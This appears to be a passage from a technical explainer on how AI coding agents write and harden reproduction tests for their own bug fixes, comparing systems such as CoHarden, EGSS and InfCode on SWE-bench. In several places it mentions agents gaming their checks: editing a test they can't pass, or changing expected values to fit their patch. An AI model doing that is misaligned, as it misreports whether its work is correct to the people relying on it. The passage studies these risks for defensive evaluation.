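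This kind of memory is especially useful when a test is over-specific. In one Django task, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, and decided to implement it. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. A pass on such a task is better evidence that the model remembers the project's history than that it can fix an unfamiliar bug.

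A model that has memorized the fix also has an advantage in writing the reproduction test, because the fix may show what the repaired program should return. Results on well-known public projects could therefore overstate how well agents write tests for new bugs.

### What the judge's errors do to findings on reproduction tests

Held-out tests are sometimes wrong and fail a correct patch, as may have happened in about 17% of the failures in the BOBA experiment. So when an agent's own test passes and the held-out tests fail, the agent hasn't necessarily approved its own mistake.

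An invented example shows how much errors in held-out tests can matter. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 patches, of which 750 are right. Its own test passes on 80% of the right patches and 20% of the wrong ones, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 4. The held-out tests give the wrong result for 10% of the right patches and 10% of the wrong ones, and their errors are independent of those of the agent's test.

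| | Own test passes | Own test fails | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right patch, held-out tests pass | 540 | 135 | 675 |
| Right patch, held-out tests fail | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Wrong patch, held-out tests pass | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Wrong patch, held-out tests fail | 45 | 180 | 225 |

In 105 cases, the agent's test passes but the held-out tests fail, and in 60 of these the patch is correct. A researcher who relied on the held-out tests would count all 105 as the agent's mistakes. By that count, the agent's test would pass on 78% of correct patches (545 of 700) and 35% of wrong ones (105 of 300), a likelihood ratio of only 2.2. This problem grows as agents improve, because there are more correct patches to reject by mistake and fewer wrong ones.

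The error can also make an agent's test look better than it is. Reproduction tests and developers' tests both tend to focus on the symptom in the issue, so they can miss the same case. In the Django task about `escape()`, a reproduction test that checked only that function would have passed on Trae's patch. The official tests passed too, so a study would have counted the patch as good and the agent's test result as correct.

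The labels for the reproduction tests have a similar weakness. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* takes both the reference patches and the held-out tests for its 433 issues from SWE-bench Verified. A generated test counts as wrong if it fails on the reference patch, even if the issue also allows the behaviour the test expects. In some of the 86 issues where the patch and the test both counted as wrong, the agent may have based both on a reasonable reading of the issue that the developers didn't choose.

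Experiments that compare two prompts are less vulnerable to errors in the held-out tests, since the same tests grade both sets of patches. Such errors would usually make a real difference look smaller rather than create one. But the comparison could miss a benefit if the agent's own tests mainly improved behaviour that the held-out tests don't check. Chen and colleagues found that requiring test files left GPT-5.2's total at 359 solved issues, but they couldn't have seen that kind of improvement.

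Researchers can reduce the problem by checking the held-out tests first. Lu and colleagues began with 1,144 tasks and used a language model to remove those whose official tests were weak or depended on one implementation. They also dropped tasks whose bugs were too easy to reproduce, which left 619. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests still rejected half of the correct patches in this cleaner set, so most of those rejections were probably caused by errors in the model's own tests.

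## Making the check more independent of the patch

An agent's test is a better check if its expected values don't come from the patch and if it rejects patches that are clearly wrong. In one 2026 experiment, an agent wrote its test before its patch, then tightened the test against deliberately wrong patches. This raised the resolution rate by eight percentage points and the cost by half. Telling an agent to try to break its own patch is simpler but didn't help when researchers tried it. The hardest failure to remove is a misreading of the issue that the patch and the test share, because every extra test from the same model may repeat it.

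### Working out the expected result before there is a patch

The easiest remedy is to prompt the agent to write its test before it edits any source code. The agent then can't copy the patch's output into the test, because there is no patch yet. It can still misread the issue, so the prompt should also specify where expected values may come from.

*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* describes a repair system, CoHarden, that begins this way. Its prompt separates what the reporter saw, such as inputs and error messages, from what the reporter believes about the cause or the right behaviour. The agent reuses the inputs exactly. It may use the reporter's expected value only if an independent source, such as the documentation, an existing test or a mathematical definition, supports that value. Otherwise, the agent should test a property that any correct fix must preserve.

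In the web shop, one such property is that the pages have room for every result and the last page isn't empty:

```python
for items in range(1, 100):
    pages = page_count(items, 10)
    assert (pages - 1) * 10 < items <= pages * 10
```

The agent doesn't have to supply any page counts. The original code and the patch that deletes the `+ 1` fail the test, and both patches that round up pass. The range starts at 1 because the issue doesn't say how many pages an empty search should have.

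*ExecCritic* (2026) gives this job to a separate test-writing agent, which works on the unfixed code and never receives a patch. Its prompt requires it to consider at least one other plausible interpretation of the issue. As a fallback, the agent asserts the weakest observable property that the issue guarantees and the buggy code violates. A weak assertion is less likely to reject a correct patch but more likely to accept a wrong one. For example, the assertion "fewer than three pages for 20 results" follows directly from the customer's complaint, but a function that always returned 1 would pass it.

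Writing the test first, on its own, improved CoHarden's tests but not its patches. With GPT-5-mini on 433 issues, the share of fail-to-pass tests rose from 72.7% to 82.6%, while the resolution rate barely changed, from 61.4% to 61.0%. Google's experiment also found that the order made almost no difference to the patches. Writing the test first doesn't seem to cost extra. CoHarden's test and first patch cost an average of $0.49 per issue, compared with $0.56 for an agent that wrote both together.

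Another approach, which takes more work, is to repair the bug under several readings of the program. The system in *Adversarial Reasoning for Repair Based on Inferred Program Intent* (2025) infers several possible intentions behind the code, writes tests for each, and starts with three patches per intention. In the shop example, the intentions might be "every result needs a page" and "only full pages count". This keeps one misreading from shaping every patch, but a test that assumes one reading can't show which reading is right, so that choice has to be made another way.

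### Asking the agent to break its own patch

Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, tried a hostile self-review on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, using a small open model, Qwen3-Coder 30B. After the agent submitted a patch, they prompted it to assume the patch was wrong and look for a concrete reason why. The agent had to derive the correct result from the issue before looking at what its patch returned. It also had to reject fixes that only hid the symptom, and try empty, boundary and malformed inputs. It could repeat this review up to three times.

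With reviews, the agent resolved 184 issues and used 4.6 times as many steps as a single attempt without review, which resolved 189. The five-issue difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the reviews helped. Between 78% and 85% of them changed no code. The agent also kept returning to the place it had first edited, averaging only 1.10 distinct locations per issue. Independent retries, which started from scratch, resolved 221 issues and used about 30% fewer steps than the reviews.

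A stronger model might make better use of the same prompt. But the BOBA reviewers, which included much stronger models, were also barely better than guessing when they judged code in fresh sessions.

The same researchers had more success with a mechanical check. Their search procedure tries up to eight combinations of a suspected location and a repair approach. For each resulting patch, it runs the agent's reproduction twice, once with the patch and once with the patch removed, and assigns a score:

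- **1.0** if the reproduction fails without the patch and passes with it, or **1.2** if the existing tests also pass and the reproduction runs the changed lines
- **0.3** if it passes with the patch but the run without the patch gives no clear result
- **0** if it passes both times, in which case the system also stops trying that location

A score of at least 1.0 can end the search. Mohsin and colleagues then removed one part of the procedure at a time:

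| Version | Issues resolved | Steps per resolved issue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full procedure | 264 (52.8%) | 503 |
| Without early stopping | 264 (52.8%) | 728 |
| Without the checks on existing tests and changed lines | 261 (52.2%) | 511 |
| Without dropping locations | 256 (51.2%) | 598 |
| Four combinations instead of eight | 246 (49.2%) | 452 |
| Without the run that removes the patch | 237 (47.4%) | 665 |
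| Eight ordinary attempts | 234 (46.8%) | 1,179 |

The system lost most of its advantage over eight ordinary attempts when it stopped running the reproduction test on the unpatched code. This run takes little time and catches tests that never exercised the bug, such as `assert page_count(25, 10) == 3` in the shop.

The check can't detect a misreading shared by the test and the patch, though. If the test wrongly expects 2 pages for 25 results, the patch that deletes the `+ 1` would score at least 1.0.

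### Hardening the test against wrong patches

CoHarden's second phase deals with tests that leave out important cases. It uses mutants, the deliberately wrong versions of a patch described earlier, but makes them from the agent's own patch because a new bug has no reference patch. The whole loop works like this:

1. The agent writes a test, without editing the source code, and confirms that it fails.
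2. The agent looks for the root cause and for similar code that may have the same fault. It strengthens the test and writes a patch. The test must fail without the patch and pass with it.
3. A model writes up to 12 mutants of the patch, three for each of the four kinds of bad fix listed earlier.
4. The system runs each mutant on the new test and on the previous version of the test. It calculates the share of mutants that the new test accepts but the previous one rejected.
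5. If that share is above 20%, the test has become laxer. The system restores the test from step 1, keeps the patch and starts another round. If the share is 20% or less and the test has changed in substance, the system submits the test and the patch. If the test hasn't changed, the loop continues.
6. At the start of another round, the agent sees a mutant that its test accepted. The prompt warns that the patch may have the same blind spot as the test and asks the agent to strengthen both.

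The loop runs for at most five rounds. The previous test in step 4 is a fairly weak substitute for the developers' test. A mutant that passes both versions of the test doesn't count towards the 20%, so the loop can end with a test that still accepts many wrong patches.

The researchers tested the two phases separately, again with OpenHands and GPT-5-mini on the 433 issues. They also tried giving the agent five rounds of general feedback to review and improve its work, without any mutants.

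| Version | Issues resolved | Fail-to-pass tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full CoHarden | 69.4% | 78.9% |
| Without the test-first phase | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Without hardening | 61.0% | 82.6% |
| Without either (plain cogeneration) | 61.4% | 72.7% |
| Plain cogeneration with general feedback | 63.8% | 66.7% |

Neither phase helped much without the other. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* attributes this to the phases addressing different failures. If the first test and patch already share a misreading, tightening them against mutants doesn't remove it. If the first test is right but too lenient, the agent stops too early unless it sees a wrong patch that passes. The general feedback added about two points, so extra rounds alone probably explain only a small part of the improvement.

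The researchers ran each version once, so the small differences between the lower rows may be due to chance. The full system's gain over plain cogeneration is about 35 issues, probably too many to be due to chance.

Most of that gain came in the second round, when the resolution rate rose from 61.0% to 67.8%. Only 106 of the 433 issues still needed new mutants by then. Writing mutants accounted for 9.5% of the total cost of $0.84 per issue.

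Some tests became wrong as they became stricter. The share of fail-to-pass tests fell from 83.3% after the first step to 78.9% at the end, a net loss of about 19 tests. In the shop, an agent might respond to a mutant by adding `assert page_count(0, 10) == 0`, which would reject the developers' fix if that fix returns 1 for an empty search. A benchmark that measures only the fail-to-pass rate would therefore rank the version without hardening higher, even though it fixes fewer bugs.

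Hardening also works best when the agent's patch is nearly right. If the patch is wrong, a mutant of it could be the correct fix, and the loop would then lead the agent to write a test that rejects that fix. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* suggests that the gains level off after the third round because the agent tightens the test around what its patch already does and adjusts the patch to what the test already accepts.

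The improvement carried over to stronger models. With GPT-5.4, CoHarden resolved 76.2% of the issues, compared with 70.0% for plain cogeneration. With Claude Opus 4.5, it resolved 78.7%, compared with 70.8%. The cost per issue rose from $4.26 to $6.69 with GPT-5.4 and from $13.99 to $18.07 with Opus 4.5. These costs are upper limits because they include no discount for text that the model reads repeatedly.

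The comparison with stronger models doesn't include an agent that writes only a patch. Chen and colleagues' plain mini-SWE-agent resolved 74.4% of the full 500 issues with Opus 4.5, above the 70.8% for cogeneration here. The sets of issues and the scaffolds differ, but CoHarden's advantage over a good simple agent may be closer to four percentage points than eight.

### Training the model to write stricter tests

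A company that trains its own model can try to build in this skill. Mohsin and colleagues first trained Qwen3-Coder 30B on selected repair trajectories and then used reinforcement learning. Most of the reward came from producing a correct patch. The reward rose if the model's test rejected mutants of that patch and wrong patches from other attempts, and fell if the test accepted a wrong patch or rejected a correct one.

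The researchers then had the original and trained models write tests for the same set of patches. The original model's tests accepted 68.0% of the correct patches and 30.0% of the wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. The trained model's tests accepted 80.0% of the correct patches and 12.6% of the wrong ones, a ratio of about 6.3. When the original model wrote the patches and the trained model only checked them, the resolution rate rose from 31.9% to 36.5% on 270 issues held out from training.

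Part of the improvement was specific to the kinds of error used in training. The trained model's tests rejected 91% of mutants of those kinds, but only 74% of wrong patches that other systems had written while trying to fix the bug. A test that rejects every mutant may therefore still accept many realistic mistakes. Training also requires a supply of bugs with reliable held-out tests, so it is more practical for model developers than for someone with one bug to fix.

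### Pooling the tests from several attempts

Another way to cover more cases is to have the agent attempt the same issue several times and combine the tests, which may use different inputs. Mao and colleagues do this in EGSS, which has two stages.

The first stage produces up to eight patches. At most steps the model has an obvious next action, such as reading the file it has just found. When the model is less certain which tool to use, the system samples four possible actions, and a small judge model scores them. The system continues with the most promising partial attempts instead of running eight independent ones from beginning to end.

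The second stage chooses a patch:

1. The system collects the steps from all the attempts in which the agent wrote or ran tests and debugging code.
2. An agent reads these steps, the issue and the repository. It combines the useful tests into one file and adds missing edge cases and existing regression tests.
3. Another agent runs this file on every patch. The system keeps the patches whose pass rate is above a set threshold.
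4. Three different models each choose one of the remaining patches, and the majority decides.

The threshold in step 3 means that a patch can survive one bad test, unlike the strict filters in the earlier section. With eight patches per issue on SWE-bench Verified, the gains built up as follows:

| Method | Kimi K2 | GLM-4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt | 63.2% | 65.8% |
| Eight ordinary attempts, with models judging the patches | 66.4% | 68.2% |
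| Eight attempts from the guided search, with models judging the patches | 70.0% | 71.0% |
| Eight attempts from the guided search, with pooled tests | 72.2% | 74.6% |

Kimi K2 gained nine points in total, 3.2 from extra attempts with a judge to choose between them, 3.6 from guiding the search, and the last 2.2 from the pooled tests. The pooled tests added only 1.2 points with ordinary attempts. They helped GLM-4.6 more, adding 3.6 points with the guided search and 2.2 without it.

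EGSS used about 28% fewer tokens than ordinary repeated sampling, but it still takes far more work than a single attempt. It also doesn't guarantee independence, because all eight attempts come from one model and may misread the issue in the same way. With Kimi K2, at least one of the eight patches was correct for 78.8% of issues, but in many of those cases EGSS didn't choose a correct one.

### Setting a test writer against a patch writer

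Some systems give the test and the patch to separate agents with opposing jobs. In *InfCode* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), one agent writes tests for the issue and another writes a patch that passes them. When the patch passes, the test writer rereads the issue for cases its tests missed and adds harder tests. The patch writer then has to improve its patch if it fails them. The exchange ends when a patch passes the strengthened tests unchanged, or after a fixed number of rounds. A third agent chooses the best of the patches written along the way.

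Having a separate agent write the tests is another remedy for missing cases, and it also prevents the patch writer from changing a test that it can't pass. With DeepSeek-V3, InfCode resolved 121 of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite. It resolved 109 without the repeated exchange between the test writer and the patch writer, and 97 without the agent that chooses between patches, so choosing between patches made the larger difference.

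*Beyond Fixed Tests* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system, Agent-CoEvo, which doesn't assume that the patches or the tests are correct. It keeps a group of each and runs every test on every patch. A patch's score is the number of tests it passes, multiplied by the number of patches in the group with the same results, including itself. A test's score is the sum of the scores of the patches that pass it. A model then combines pairs of high-scoring patches into new patches, does the same with the tests, and the process repeats.

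This scoring rewards agreement, which can be a problem. Suppose the shop's agents produce three patches that delete the `+ 1` and one that rounds up. They also produce three tests, all of which fail on the original code:

| What the test expects | Deleting the `+ 1` | Rounding up | Score of the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 pages for 20 results | Passes | Passes | 20 |
| 2 pages for 20 results and 3 for 25 | Fails | Passes | 2 |
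| 2 pages for 25 results | Passes | Fails | 18 |

Each patch passes two tests. The three wrong patches have the same results, so each scores 3 × 2 = 6, while the correct patch scores 1 × 2 = 2. The wrong test in the last row gets 3 × 6 = 18 points, and the rigorous test in the middle row gets 2. With three correct patches and one wrong one, these scores would be reversed. The method therefore helps when the model usually understands the issue, and reinforces the model's mistake when it usually doesn't.

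The researchers behind CoHarden tested both systems on the same 433 issues as their own. They used InfCode's published code but had to rebuild Agent-CoEvo themselves. The table shows the resolution rate and the average cost per issue:

| Model | Plain cogeneration | InfCode | Agent-CoEvo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% ($0.56) | 61.5% ($0.77) | 58.2% ($0.88) |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% ($4.26) | 73.2% ($7.25) | 73.5% ($8.79) |
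| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.8% ($13.99) | 74.4% ($26.91) | 74.7% ($28.43) |

With GPT-5-mini, neither system was clearly better than a single agent that wrote both the test and the patch. With the stronger models, both systems scored three to four points higher than the single agent, at roughly double the cost. CoHarden resolved more issues than either system with both stronger models, and cost less. These results come from the developers of a competing system, so an independent comparison would be useful.

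Separate agents that use the same model can still misread the issue in the same way. A test-writing agent pushed to find new objections may also invent requirements. With GPT-5-mini, InfCode's tests were fail-to-pass for 69.6% of the issues, a slightly lower share than with plain cogeneration.

### A fresh session, a second model or a person

The agent's own conversation can also limit its tests, since it contains everything the agent has assumed so far. In Sion and April's study of three small services, described earlier, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote correct programs, but its tests missed some of the 46 planted faults. Sion and April then had other sessions write tests for the same programs to see whether a new session would help.

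In the most thorough version, the verifier first wrote its tests from the specification alone. The researchers froze those tests, then showed the verifier the program and up to six mutants that its tests had missed, and let it add more tests.

| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults caught | Tests that wrongly failed the reference program | Extra tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The session that wrote the program | 85.1% | 0.6% | None |
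| Same model, new session, specification only | 90.6% | 1.9% | 67,000 |
| Same model, new session, program visible | 93.7% | 1.0% | 76,000 |
| Same model, new session, both stages | 95.4% | 0.7% | 126,000 |
| GPT-5.5, both stages | 85.1% | 2.3% | 70,000 |

A new session with the same model caught the payment-retry fault and another of the same kind in six of ten chances, while the original session's tests never caught either. Some of the improvement may come from extra effort rather than the fresh start, because the new session used all its tokens on testing.

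The other company's model did no better than the original session. The study compared only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 used just over half as many tokens as Sonnet 5.5 for the same two stages, so the result may reflect those particular models more than the use of a second model in general. More importantly, because the study had no faulty programs, it couldn't measure whether a second model would catch a misreading by the first.

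There is little evidence on whether using a second model from a different company makes the check more reliable. In the BOBA reviews, some models were much stricter with other models' code than with their own, but they also rejected more of the correct code. In *ORACLE-SWE*, tests from a stronger model raised a weaker model's resolution rate by 19 to 28 points. How well the second model understands the issue may therefore matter more than which company made it.

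Independent tests also cause false alarms. Individual tests were rarely wrong, but requiring every test to pass would have blocked 8 of the 15 correct programs in the two-stage version. That count excludes false failures caused by a bug in the researchers' software, which ran many tests without their inputs. In one case, the agent that wrote the program recognized that the problem was how the software called the tests, and left its code unchanged.

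This suggests that when a new test fails, the patch writer should receive the input, the observed result and the requirement that the patch seems to violate. It should be able to dispute the test by citing the issue, but not edit the test. Sion and April also withheld the test's code so that the agent couldn't fit its program to the test. *SWINGARENA* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division of work to evaluate models, where one model submits patches and another acts as reviewer and writes tests.

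Some questions can only be settled by someone who knows what the program is for. When the same model saw only the specification, it reported at least one open question in 91% of runs. For example, it asked whether case-insensitive matching should also cover letters outside the English alphabet, which it never raised in the session where it wrote the program. An agent could write a hundred tests without finding out how many pages an empty search in the shop should have, but a developer could answer in a few seconds.

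A full review takes a lot of a person's time, so it makes sense to ask them to decide on specific expected results first. Sion and April recommend that a person approve a list of required behaviours before the agent writes any code, though their experiment didn't test this step.

### Checking a patch and its test

A reviewer who receives a patch with its reproduction test can work through these steps in order:

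1. Read the issue before opening the patch or the test. Write down the expected result for the reported input and for at least one related input.
2. Compare those results with the values in the test. If the issue and the documentation don't settle a value, ask the reporter or a maintainer.
3. Remove the patch and run the test. It should fail because of the reported bug, not because of an import error or a missing setting.
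4. Restore the final version of the patch. Run the test again, along with the existing tests for the code it changes.
5. Check whether the agent changed an expected value after writing the patch. If it did, look for a reason in the issue.
6. Break the patch on purpose, for example by removing part of it or returning a fixed answer for the test's input. If the test still passes, add the missing case.
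7. Search for other code with the same fault, and try the patch on inputs that the test leaves out.
8. If a mistake would be costly, have a person or a fresh session write new tests from the issue alone, and investigate any failure before changing the patch.
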